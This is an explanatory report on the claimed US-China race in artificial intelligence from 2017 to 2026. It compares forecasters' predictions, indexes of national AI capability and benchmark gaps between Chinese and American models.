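In his essay, Allison used their projection in a much wider comparison. He called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in AI for both business and defence, and supported this with indicators under six headings.

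| Heading | Examples from Allison's essay |
|---|---|
| Products | 900 million Chinese users of WeChat Pay, against 22 million American users of Apple Pay; 70 per cent of the world drone market for the Chinese company DJI |
| Financial markets | Nine of the twenty most valuable internet companies were Chinese, up from two five years earlier |
| Papers and patents | The Allen Institute projection; 2.5 times as many AI patent filings as the United States in 2018 |
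| International contests | Chinese teams in the top five places of a 2018 face recognition competition |
| Talent | 185,000 computer science graduates a year, against 65,000 |
| National environment | Five Chinese willing to share personal data for each one unwilling, while Americans were evenly divided |

Several of these figures measure something other than AI. Chinese consumers had largely skipped credit cards, which explains much of the gap in mobile payments, and DJI's sales owe a good deal to cheap manufacturing. Allison would answer that payments produce the data on which AI companies depend. He warned that patents vary in quality, and he also listed American strengths, such as the ability to recruit worldwide. His overall judgement depended on how he weighted each factor. He expected the United States to keep its lead in advanced semiconductors for the next ten years, but he thought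 brainpower mattered more than computing power in AI. A reader who thought computing power mattered more could use the same figures to put the United States well ahead.

### How soon

The forecasts had less in common than the headlines suggested.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt | November 2017 | American lead to continue for five years, with the two countries then "possibly" level |
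| Allen at CNAS | December 2017 | Chinese dominance likely without a massive change in American policy; no date |
| Lee in *AI Superpowers* | September 2018 | China soon to match or even overtake the United States in developing and deploying AI |
| Cady and Etzioni | March 2019 | More Chinese than American papers in the top 10 per cent by 2020 and in the top 1 per cent by 2025 |
| Allison in The National Interest | December 2019 | Narrow American lead for five years, after which China would catch up and quickly pass |

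Schmidt's forecast was far milder than his summary of the Chinese plan, and here too reporters made it stronger. Breaking Defense wrote that he expected China to catch up with the United States in about five years and pass it "extremely quickly", but in the transcript he used those words only about catching up.

The date also moved from late 2022, when Schmidt's five years would have ended, to late 2024, when the five years in Allison's essay ended. Schmidt almost certainly helped to write that essay. Both men thought the United States was still ahead at the time, but they were most alarmed by how fast the gap was closing.

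### How "AI arms race" spread

The phrase "AI arms race" predates the Chinese plan. AI and robotics researchers used it in a July 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, which did not focus on China. By August 2017, writers were applying it to great powers. That month, Wired published an article headlined "For Superpowers, Artificial Intelligence Fuels New Global Arms Race", and an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations described the plan as China's opening move in a "global race to dominate AI".

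The most quoted sentence came from Russian president Vladimir Putin, who told students on 1 September 2017 that whoever becomes the leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world", as reported by Meyer (2017) in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) credits him with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics. According to AP's *Putin* (2017), he said in the same answer that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly, and promised that Russia would share what it knew. Few of those who quoted him on China mentioned this part of his answer.

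Zwetsloot and colleagues measured how common the phrase "AI arms race" had become by November 2018. Google had fewer than 300 results for it before 2016 and more than 50,000 by then. LexisNexis, a database of news and legal texts, had gone from a handful of articles containing the phrase to a new one almost every week. Google's totals are rough estimates and include articles that attack the idea, such as the one by Zwetsloot and colleagues. Interest in AI of every kind was also growing quickly, but these factors don't fully explain an increase of more than 150 times.

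CSET researchers later studied the wider theme of AI as a competition between countries. In May 2021 CSET published a search of more than seven million LexisNexis articles from 2012 to 2020, in which this theme was more common than the three others compared: AI as a source of killer robots, as an economic gold rush and as the end of work. *Mainframes*, an earlier CSET study in the same series, looked at what people used the competition theme for. Americans who invoked it to urge action came most often from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department. The opinion-heavy site Defense One carried more of these appeals than Reuters, and also more criticism of the theme.

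Some of the best-known proponents of this view disliked the phrase "arms race". Defense One reported that Schmidt objected to it partly because AI is not itself a weapon. According to the transcript, he was responding to a State Department official who had asked whether technology companies would accept limits on AI to prevent an arms race. Schmidt questioned the premise, then warned against premature regulation. He wanted the public investment that "Sputnik moment" suggests rather than the arms control that "arms race" suggests.

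Lee preferred to compare AI competition with the early export of steam engines and lightbulbs, and he feared mass unemployment more than war. Zwetsloot and colleagues thought these warnings came too late in a book with *Superpowers* in its title. The Economist had already summarised his thesis in a headline, writing that China would prevail in a struggle for "AI supremacy".

### The race reading in Washington

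A House subcommittee on information technology began holding hearings on AI in February 2018, and in September its Republican chairman and senior Democrat published a white paper, *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018). They concluded that American leadership in AI was "no longer guaranteed" and were particularly concerned that an authoritarian country such as Russia or China might overtake the United States. Their chief recommendation was more federal spending on research and development.

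Hurd and Kelly made a case similar to Allen and Kania's. Witnesses from the chip companies Nvidia and Intel testified that American research funding was flat or falling behind while other governments raised theirs. Hurd and Kelly added that Chinese spending on research and development had grown by 200 per cent between 2000 and 2015, and that the National Science Board expected it to pass American spending by the end of 2018. Both figures cover all kinds of research, so they do not show how much either country was spending on AI.

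In February 2019, President Trump signed an order that created the American AI Initiative and directed federal agencies to prioritize AI in their research budgets and open more of their data and computing power to researchers. The order provided no new money and referred to strategic competitors without naming China. The next day, the Pentagon released a summary of its own AI strategy, which named China and Russia as making significant investments in AI for military purposes.

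Congress established the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defence act of August 2018. Schmidt became its chairman and Work its vice-chairman. Both men had called for a national strategy in November 2017, and they now led the body responsible for proposing one. In their interim report of November 2019, the commissioners wrote that AI could not be separated from the strategic competition with China and that America's position as the leading innovator was under threat. They acknowledged how little they could foresee, comparing themselves to Americans of the late nineteenth century wondering how electricity would change war.

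The theme had reached the US presidential campaign by June 2019, when Pete Buttigieg warned at a Democratic debate that China could soon "run circles around us in artificial intelligence". Andrew Yang raised the subject at a later debate. *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang, 2019), which argued for a mixture of competition and cooperation, opened with Yang's remarks.

It is hard to say how much of this policy came from the belief that China was racing to dominate AI. The Pentagon had started Project Maven, which used AI to sort through drone video, in April 2017, three months before the Chinese plan. The strategies of 2017 and 2018 also turned towards rivalry with China for many reasons besides AI. The alarm seems to have changed official language and institutions faster than budgets. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced in September 2018 that it would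 put more than $2 billion into new and existing AI programmes. But the large increase in civilian research funding and the easier immigration that Schmidt had asked for had not arrived by the end of 2019.

### Who stood to gain

Critics have since argued that the claim that China was racing to dominate AI served the interests of those who promoted it. Transformer collected several examples from this period. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build AI with human-level general abilities, and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on technologies such as face recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The defence contractor Booz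 Allen and a Washington think tank paid for an article in The Atlantic that described the technological contest as comparable to the space race.

Two later works make the charge more general. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the claim that the race began as a fiction, because a race needs two competitors trying to win and China did not see AI development that way. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the arms race story as a political tool for keeping regulation light. Its American examples include a 2025 statement by Senator Ted Cruz. Zuckerberg's testimony shows that companies were already using China to argue for light regulation by 2018, but this was not yet the main use of the China argument. Allen, Kania and Schmidt mostly asked for research money, skilled immigrants and a faster-moving Pentagon.

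Schmidt was the most exposed to the charge, since he chaired both Alphabet and a Pentagon advisory board in 2017. When an audience member at the CNAS conference asked how technology companies and the national security agencies should relate to each other, Schmidt said that he could not recommend Alphabet products to the military and never would. He did not see a large conflict in practice, because military procurement was so different from the technology business and he expected new companies closer to the military's mission to do most of the work. His answer addressed direct sales but not the wider benefits to Alphabet of public research funding and a larger supply of engineers, though he was open about wanting foreign scientists to work for his company.

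Schmidt's involvement was less open in 2019. Allison wrote that he had worked on his essay with a prominent technology leader, whom he thanked at the end but did not name. The essay quoted Schmidt approvingly in the third person and presented his commission as the body that would devise America's strategy. In August 2020, the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* reissued nearly the same text with Schmidt as co-author. This does not make the figures on Chinese payments and patents less accurate, but the first readers could not consider Schmidt's position when they judged the choice of figures.

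Transformer acknowledges that some advocates were true believers with legitimate concerns. In Lee's case, belief and financial interest are hard to separate. He had invested heavily in Chinese AI start-ups and gained from enthusiasm about them, but that work had also given him a knowledge of Chinese companies that few of his American readers had.

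## The case that China was well behind

Some analysts who thought the race interpretation went too far had earlier helped to create it. Elsa Kania, who had feared Chinese dominance in September 2017, wrote five months later in CNAS's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018) that China's rise in AI was "often hyped and sensationalized". Paul Triolo and Kai-Fu Lee wrote a paper on China's advantages in December 2017. By the end of February 2018, Triolo and Goodrich were dismissing as unfounded reports that China had already overtaken the United States. They still considered China a strong competitor but thought it lagged significantly in basic theory and advanced chips, where they expected government money to take time to show results.

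### The AI Potential Index

In March 2018 Ding quantified the gap with his AI Potential Index, which estimates a country's share of the world's AI capability on a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 100 would mean that one country controlled all of it. He used measurable proxies for each of four drivers and expressed them as percentages of the world total.

| Driver | Proxy | China (%) | United States (%) |
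|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production, 2015 | 4 | 50 |
| Hardware | Financing of FPGA chip-makers, 2017 | 7.6 | 42.4 |
| Data | Mobile users, 2016 | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts | 13.1 | 26.2 |
| Research and algorithms | Presentations at the AAAI conference, 2015 | 20.5 | 48.4 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies, 2017 | 23 | 42 |
| Commercial sector | Investment in AI companies, 2012–2016 | 6.6 | 43.4 |
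| Commercial sector | Equity funding of AI start-ups, 2017 | 48 | 38 |

FPGAs are chips whose circuits the buyer can rearrange after manufacture, and AAAI is a leading annual research conference. Ding averaged the proxies within each driver and then averaged the four drivers, giving each the same weight:

China: (5.8 + 20 + 16.8 + 25.9) / 4 = 17.1

United States: (46.2 + 5.5 + 37.3 + 41.1) / 4 = 32.5

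He rounded the scores to 17 and 33, so China had about half the American total. Axios presented this as a measure of quality in its headline, *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* (2018). But the index mostly counts resources, and a country with half as many researchers and companies can still produce a face recognition program as good as any other.

Ding also used the index to test an argument from Qi Lu, then Baidu's chief operating officer. Lu regarded data as the "primary means of production" in AI and expected China's lead in data to outweigh its other deficits. To find out how important data would have to be, Ding multiplied the data driver by a factor x, divided the other three by x, and set the two countries' totals equal:

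20x + 48.5/x = 5.5x + 124.6/x

Here 48.5 and 124.6 are the sums of the other three drivers for China and the United States. The equation simplifies to 14.5x = 76.1/x, so x² is about 5.25 and x is about 2.29. Data's weight is multiplied by x and each other driver's weight is divided by x, so data becomes x², or about 5.2, times as important as each of the others. Ding wrote "over four times" because he had worked out only that both adjustments were by a factor of more than two. With the exact figure, data would need almost two-thirds of the total weight for China to match the United States.

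### How far the score depends on its ingredients

Ding called the index a first cut and warned that the exact numbers mattered less than their relative sizes. Data is probably the weakest part of the index. He could not find an estimate of the American share of the world's data, so he counted mobile users instead. The percentages for mobile users are also slightly inconsistent, since 1.4 billion Chinese users at 20.0 per cent imply 7 billion users worldwide, while 416.7 million American users at 5.5 per cent imply about 7.6 billion. Using the same world total for both countries would reduce China's lead by about a percentage point.

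A bigger problem is that counting users does not measure how much each one does. Lee and Triolo reported that the Chinese used phones to pay for goods 50 times more than Americans did, according to Axios' *New paper* (2017). A proxy based on payments would have given China a far larger share. But with equal weights, and the American share still at 5.5 per cent, China would have needed nearly 82 per cent of the world's data to match the American score. Ding found much lower forecasts. The president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences expected China to hold 20 per cent by 2020, and a Chinese consultancy projected 30 per cent by 2030.

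Half of each country's hardware score comes from the financing of two FPGA companies, which had raised $34.4 million in China and $192.5 million in the United States. These small sums get the same weight as each country's share of the whole semiconductor industry. The index has no separate measure for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips Ding considered best for training AI. It also leaves out supercomputers, although he noted that in June 2017 China had 159 of the 500 fastest machines and the United States had 168.

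Several figures were also old by 2018, and the commercial proxies point in different directions. China's share of the world's start-up funding rose from 11.3 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017. Ding partly hid this rise by averaging the 2017 share with investment totals for 2012 to 2016. But a single year is also a poor guide. *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, a 2019 comparison by the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, found that Chinese start-ups received more funding than American ones in 2017 but not in 2016 or 2018.

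Ding's report contains enough other figures to recalculate the index under different choices. He took his investment totals from the Wuzhen Institute, a Chinese think tank, while a report involving Tencent put China's share of the world's AI investment at 33 per cent and the United States' share at 51 per cent.

| Version of the index | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 17 | 33 |
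| Tencent's investment shares in place of the Wuzhen Institute's | 19 | 33 |
| Supercomputers added to hardware | 19 | 31 |
| Only 2017 start-up funding used for the commercial sector | 23 | 32 |
| Supercomputers added and only 2017 start-up funding used | 25 | 31 |
| Data 5.25 times as important as each other driver | 19 | 19 |

The United States stays ahead under all of these changes except the extreme weight on data, but the finding that China scored about half as much is much less secure than the finding that it was behind. The Center for Data Innovation also put China second, with a smaller gap. It divided 100 points among three economies and gave 44.2 to the United States, 32.3 to China and 23.5 to the European Union. China's total was therefore 73 per cent of the American one, against 53 per cent in Ding's index. The difference is not evidence that China had caught up in the meantime,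 because the two indexes use different measures and weights.

### Taking "AI" apart

In June 2019 Ding testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. He described an "AI abstraction problem", in which the term "AI" covers so many techniques and products that claims about who leads overall are hard to test and easy to exaggerate. He instead compared Chinese and American capabilities in three ways: by scientific inputs and outputs, such as experts, papers and patents; by layer of the industry, from chips and basic software to finished applications; and by subfield, such as computer vision and language processing. He again concluded that China was not about to overtake the United States.

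Counts of papers and patents show why such divisions matter. A July 2018 report from Tsinghua University, which Allen summarised, ranked China first in the world in AI patents, AI papers and highly cited AI papers. Ding's 2018 study cited a McKinsey finding that American and British research had more influence, and the Center for Data Innovation judged American papers the best on average. These findings are compatible because a country that publishes a great deal can have the largest number of highly cited papers even if its average paper is mediocre. National totals also overlap, since more than half of China's AI papers had co-authors abroad, according to the Tsinghua report.

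The pattern for experts was similar. The Tsinghua researchers counted 28,536 AI specialists in the United States and 18,232 in China, a much narrower gap than in Ding's index, which used a Tencent count of people employed at AI companies. But China had only 977 researchers in the top tenth worldwide, compared with 5,158 in the United States. Allen's report gives the US figure as 5,518, probably by swapping two digits.

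The ranking used the h-index, under which a researcher scores 20 after publishing 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. This favours long careers, and only a quarter of China's AI researchers had more than ten years' experience, compared with nearly half of the Americans. The difference in experience does not explain the whole gap, however. The Center for Data Innovation also reported that, of the authors at 21 leading conferences in 2018, 10,295 worked in the United States and 2,525 in China.

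China needed qualified teachers to train more researchers. Triolo and Goodrich counted fewer than a dozen Chinese universities with advanced AI programmes, compared with many dozens in the United States, and thought that most Chinese universities outside the top ten would continue to lack qualified teachers. Companies were competing for the same people. The education ministry planned to train 500 more instructors and 5,000 more top students over five years.

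China was also weak in AI frameworks, the libraries of ready-made code that most AI programmers start from. None of the most popular frameworks, such as Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, came from China. SenseTime, a Chinese computer vision company, had written its own, called Parrots, but more than two years after its announcement, none of the Chinese computer scientists Allen met outside the company had heard of it. It was unclear, even among American technology companies, how much this weakness mattered. Anyone could download the leading frameworks for free, so relying on them was less risky than relying on imported chips.

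### Chips

Chips were the strongest part of the case that China was behind. Triolo and Goodrich wrote that China had no serious competitor in GPUs, and that the one Chinese GPU company with money from the national semiconductor fund was at least ten years behind the leading products. China was also about a decade behind in FPGAs. The fund had not invested in any Chinese maker of FPGAs or general-purpose processors. More than $40 billion was going into memory chips and chip factories instead. The world's ten biggest spenders on semiconductor research spent $35.9 billion in 2017, and none of them was Chinese.

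The fund was also far smaller than the $150 billion cited in Allen and Kania's early warning. In his 2019 report, Allen wrote that its first round had invested $20.5 billion and that a second round, reportedly of $44.5 billion, would follow.

Allen also described how much even successful Chinese companies depended on foreign suppliers. When Washington cut off the telecommunications company ZTE from American components in 2018, ZTE quickly went from profit to the edge of bankruptcy. American parts, mainly semiconductors, made up about 35 per cent of the cost of materials in drones from DJI, the world's leading drone manufacturer. SenseTime ran 15,000 GPUs, a type of chip that China could neither design nor manufacture at the advanced level. Huawei had designed one of the two most advanced smartphone processors in the world, but it relied on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make it. In 2019, China's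 best chip manufacturer was only just introducing a process that Intel and Samsung had achieved in 2014.

Chinese officials heard much the same from their own experts. In late 2018 Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences gave senior lawmakers a speech that DigiChina published in English as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*. In the passage Allen quoted, Tan said that American companies led in chips, servers, operating systems, open-source algorithms, cloud services and self-driving cars. He concluded from the ZTE case that China needed control of its own core technologies. Tan, like the drafters of the 2017 plan, had an interest in more research funding. But the executives and officials Allen met in private repeatedly named top talent, technical standards, software platforms and semiconductors as China's weaknesses.

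Analysts who thought China was behind disagreed about its prospects in AI chips. Chinese planners hoped to "make a sharp turn to overtake" (*wandao chaoche*) by designing new kinds of chip for AI. In February 2018 Triolo and Goodrich considered these efforts experimental and saw no major Chinese internet company taking part. A year later Allen reported that Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei all had divisions designing AI chips, and he called China's prospects in that market strong. He pointed out that Google had made its first specialised AI chip with an older manufacturing process already widely available in China, and that Google claimed the chip was 15 to 30 times faster than GPUs of the time. This example supports only part of his argument, because the chip could run AI systems that were already trained but could not train new ones.

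### Was there a general data advantage?

Ding's index still put China ahead in data. In *Much Ado About Data* (2019), Matt Sheehan of MacroPolo questioned even that lead, although he had written an essay with Lee on China's rise in AI for the Hoover Institution the previous autumn. Sheehan compared data to labour, because an economy's performance depends on the skills and mobility of its workers as well as their number. He divided data into five dimensions.

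| Dimension | Stronger country | Sheehan's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Neither clearly | China has more users at home, but American companies draw users from the whole world |
| Depth | China | Phones record payments, meals, bicycle trips and appointments |
| Quality | United States | Records are more reliable, and more of them are digital and consistently structured |
| Diversity | United States | Users come from more countries and ethnic groups and speak more languages |
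| Access | China | Cities share data from cameras and other public systems with companies |

On quantity, Sheehan compared WeChat's 1.1 billion users with Facebook's 2.3 billion. Counting mobile users by country, as Ding did, misses a company's users abroad. Diversity of data matters because a face recognition program trained on a billion Chinese faces may struggle in Ethiopia or Norway. Sheehan also qualified China's strengths, noting that many surveillance cameras had no AI and that those that did often could not store their data well or feed it into larger systems.

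The South China Morning Post's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?* presented Sheehan's work as a challenge to the popular comparison of China with an oil power. Sheehan admitted that his ratings were relatively subjective and invited suggestions for measuring each dimension. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that the two countries were level overall, but better evidence that data was not a single quantity in which China could lead.

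Allen reached a similar view for a different reason. Training data are usually useful for only one application, so having many health records does not help a country build a driverless car. CSET's *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* likewise found that neither country had a general advantage and that comparisons made sense only sector by sector. CSET's *Messier than Oil* questioned whether raw data gave China a meaningful advantage in military AI.

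Both Sheehan and Allen added that data might become less important. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had learned Go by playing against itself, without records of human games. Such systems use heavy computation to produce their own examples, so if they proved widely useful, chips and researchers would become more valuable and user data less so. Ding also saw a risk in China's closed internet, because it reserved Chinese data for Chinese companies but would exclude them from any international pooling of data.

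### The reply from the race reading

Most of these findings described a single moment, so someone who believed in the race could accept nearly all of them and still expect China to win. Ding's own figures show that some of the inputs were changing fast. China's share of presentations at the AAAI conference rose from 12.1 per cent in 2010 to 20.5 per cent in 2015, while the American share fell from 55.2 to 48.4 per cent. More than half of the AI companies ever founded in China dated from 2014 to 2016. China had 76 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in 2014 and 159 in 2017. The Center for Data Innovation counted 219 in 2019, when the United States had 116.

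Allen emphasized Chinese weaknesses but expected the gaps to narrow. He thought China would secure a defensible advantage in many AI application markets within five years, barring a major change in American policy or a Chinese economic crisis. In chips, he forecast only that Chinese companies would move closer to foreign ones in many parts of the market. Ding suggested calculating his index for earlier years to project a trend, but did not do so in the study.

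The inputs grew unevenly, which makes any such projection risky. China's trade deficit in integrated circuits had more than doubled since 2005, despite years of state support. Start-up funding had shifted in China's favour faster than any other proxy, but that trend reversed in 2018. Allen reported that several leading Chinese investors suspected a bubble, and that layoffs at technology companies had been heavy enough to lower office prices in Beijing's technology districts.

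The other reply was Lee's argument that AI had entered an age of implementation. Stanford Engineering's *Who is winning the artificial intelligence race?* reported a talk in which he said that China had taken the lead, although Americans had made key breakthroughs. If he was right, Ding's index gave too much weight to research. It also did not directly measure how widely people and businesses used AI. The Center for Data Innovation did include adoption, and ranked China first on that measure.

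Some researchers at leading Western laboratories told Allen that they agreed with Lee, because other institutions quickly copied any breakthrough. Many of the people Allen spoke to in China disagreed and expected the shortage of top talent to hold the country back. Even if Lee was right, the shortage of advanced chips would remain a problem, because an engineer who copies a published algorithm still needs hardware to run it.

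Ding later challenged the claim about applications directly in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, which distinguished the ability to invent from the ability to spread an invention through the whole economy. It found China weak at spreading inventions, partly because Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt earlier information technologies. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), Ding told a Senate committee that by this standard China was far from being a science and technology superpower. Lee's best examples were consumer services such as mobile payments and food delivery, where Chinese companies were very strong, while Ding considered every industry that might use AI, including the many that had barely digitised their records.

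## Did China catch up on the predicted schedule?

China did not overtake the United States in general AI capability by any of the dates Western forecasters gave. In 2026 the best Chinese models were usually about four to nine months behind the best American ones. However, Chinese scientists passed Americans in highly cited papers around the time the Allen Institute for AI had expected. Chinese companies also came to lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

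### The forecasts against the record

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| State Council: technology and applications in step with globally advanced levels | 2020 | Largely met in face and speech recognition, missed in chips |
| Cady and Etzioni: more Chinese than American papers in the top 10 per cent by citations | 2020 | Right, or nearly so |
| Schmidt: the two countries "possibly" level | Late 2022 | Wrong |
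| Allison: a narrow American lead for five years, after which China would catch up and quickly pass | From late 2024 | China came close but did not pass |
| State Council: major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | 2025 | Met for some applications, doubtful for theory |
| Cady and Etzioni: more Chinese than American papers in the top 1 per cent | 2025 | Plausible but unsettled |
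| Ding: China not about to overtake the United States | No date | Right so far |
| State Council: theory, technology and applications world-leading overall | 2030 | Not yet due |

Schmidt's five years ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023, and no Chinese model outscored it until May 2024, according to the research institute Epoch AI. In January 2025, a month after Allison's five years ended, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which briefly matched the top American model in February. Allison was nearly right about when China would come close, but American companies then moved ahead again.

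Cady and Etzioni did best of the forecasters who gave dates. The newspaper Nikkei and the publisher Elsevier later counted the top 10 per cent of AI papers by citations and found that China had about 70 per cent more of them than the United States in 2021. The evidence for 2025 is less exact. Caixin Global (2026) reported that China had 41 per cent of top papers, but it may have defined top papers differently from Cady and Etzioni, who used the top 1 per cent. Paper counts also turned out to be a poor guide to products. Caixin Global reported 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones, and American companies built every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023.

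The State Council's goals are vague, so whether China met them is open to some argument. In 2020 Chinese companies were among the best in the world at facial recognition, but they did not announce language models comparable in size to OpenAI's GPT-3 until about a year after OpenAI did. By 2025 they had world-leading open-weight models. The promised breakthroughs in basic theory are harder to find, since Chinese models still use the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017.

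Ding's judgement has held up, although he gave no date and so risked less than the others. Almost nobody on either side foresaw how much large language models would matter. Forecasts from 2017 to 2019 were mostly about face recognition, speech, self-driving cars and online services, while most comparisons since 2023 concern models that write text and code. A comparison of drones or security cameras would favour China more.

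### Measuring the gap

The best-known measure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used Arena scores to compare the United States and China. In May 2023, GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000, as Fortune (2026) reported. By March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 and a model from the Chinese company ByteDance had 1,464, according to The Next Web (2026).

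Many reports gave this difference of 39 points as 2.7 per cent, but the percentage means little because the Arena scale has no natural zero. The difference in points indicates how often voters would prefer one model to the other. They would choose the American model about 56 per cent of the time with a lead of 39 points, and about 85 per cent of the time with a lead of 300 points, as in 2023. By this measure the gap had almost closed, but Arena voters mostly judge short conversations.

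To measure the gap in time, Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, takes the best Chinese model on each day, and works out how much earlier the best American model had the same score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, from any country, were an average of four months behind closed models in 2026.

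The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. In its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave the model a score of 800, against 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On CAISI's scale, this means that the American model had about fourteen times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI put the Chinese model about eight months behind.

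The size of the lead depended heavily on the test:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97 | 100 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90 | 96 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74 | 81 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44 | 78 |
| Computer security challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32 | 71 |

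In DeepSeek's own results, V4 matched American models that were only two months old. But developers choose which results to publish, and the questions of a public test may have been in a model's training data. PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished test. CAISI is an American government body and may have an interest in the result, but it committed to its list of tests in advance.

The gap appeared to shrink during the summer of 2026. The Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model about equal to an OpenAI model from the previous December. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the figure was about 3 per cent, a record low, according to China Daily's *China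 narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

By December the trend had reversed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places in the ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, as the Chinese business site Huxiu reported in *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been four points.

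Some of that increase probably came from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and to long tasks in which a model acts as an agent. The rest looks real, because the best American score rose by seven points in just over a month while the best Chinese score rose by one. Ahmed (2026) also warned in November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

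### DeepSeek and the spread of Chinese models

DeepSeek is an offshoot of a Chinese hedge fund. Few people outside the industry had heard of it before January 2025, when its R1 model helped to wipe $1 trillion off American technology shares (Gul, 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*). Investors were alarmed by how cheaply DeepSeek seemed to have built it. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a fifth of the computation that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 two years earlier, yet R1 scored well above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index.

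DeepSeek soon had Chinese rivals. In November 2025 CAISI called Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far and saw growing depth in the Chinese industry. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax each arguably had the best Chinese model at some point in 2026. Gul contrasted this changing lead with the three American companies at the frontier, and argued that a group of strong Chinese laboratories would be harder to beat than any one of them.

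Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the best American ones are closed. Over the year to spring 2026, Chinese models made up about 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to a June 2026 article on Huxiu. Downloads are a rough measure of use because a company may download a model many times, or download it once and serve millions of people. ChatGPT remained far ahead among consumers worldwide.

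American companies were among the users of Chinese models. On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation into Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, programming and stocktaking. The chairmen's report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) attributed this to the models' low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance. It also found that the United States had no open-weight alternative that could compete on both price and quality.

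The chairmen wanted to reduce American dependence on these models. They announced their findings under the title *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), with a subtitle about China trying to get American companies "addicted". Their evidence that businesses use Chinese models is still strong, because it includes company documents and briefings. It is weaker on how common this is, and the chairmen acknowledged that much of the use is hard to track.

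They also wrote that it was no longer safe to assume Chinese models were six months behind in cybersecurity. An American developer had reported in September that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a broader set of tests and put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

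British and American government testers had found a larger difference in July. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 also failed in all 41 attempts to gain full control of a web browser's code engine, but the best American models succeeded in about 20.

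The most serious challenge to China's record concerns distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The chairmen wrote that major Chinese developers had used false accounts to collect answers from American models, and that much of China's apparent progress depended on this. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, but that analysts told Fortune it was not the only explanation for the narrowing gap. If distillation explains a large share of Chinese progress, it helps China follow closely but is a poor way to overtake, because it requires a stronger model to copy.

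The price advantage that attracted American companies may not last. In April, DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven CAISI tests. Huxiu reported that by December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index at about $1 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at about $5. A business that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has different costs, and can also modify the model and keep its data in-house.

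### Which of the four drivers mattered?

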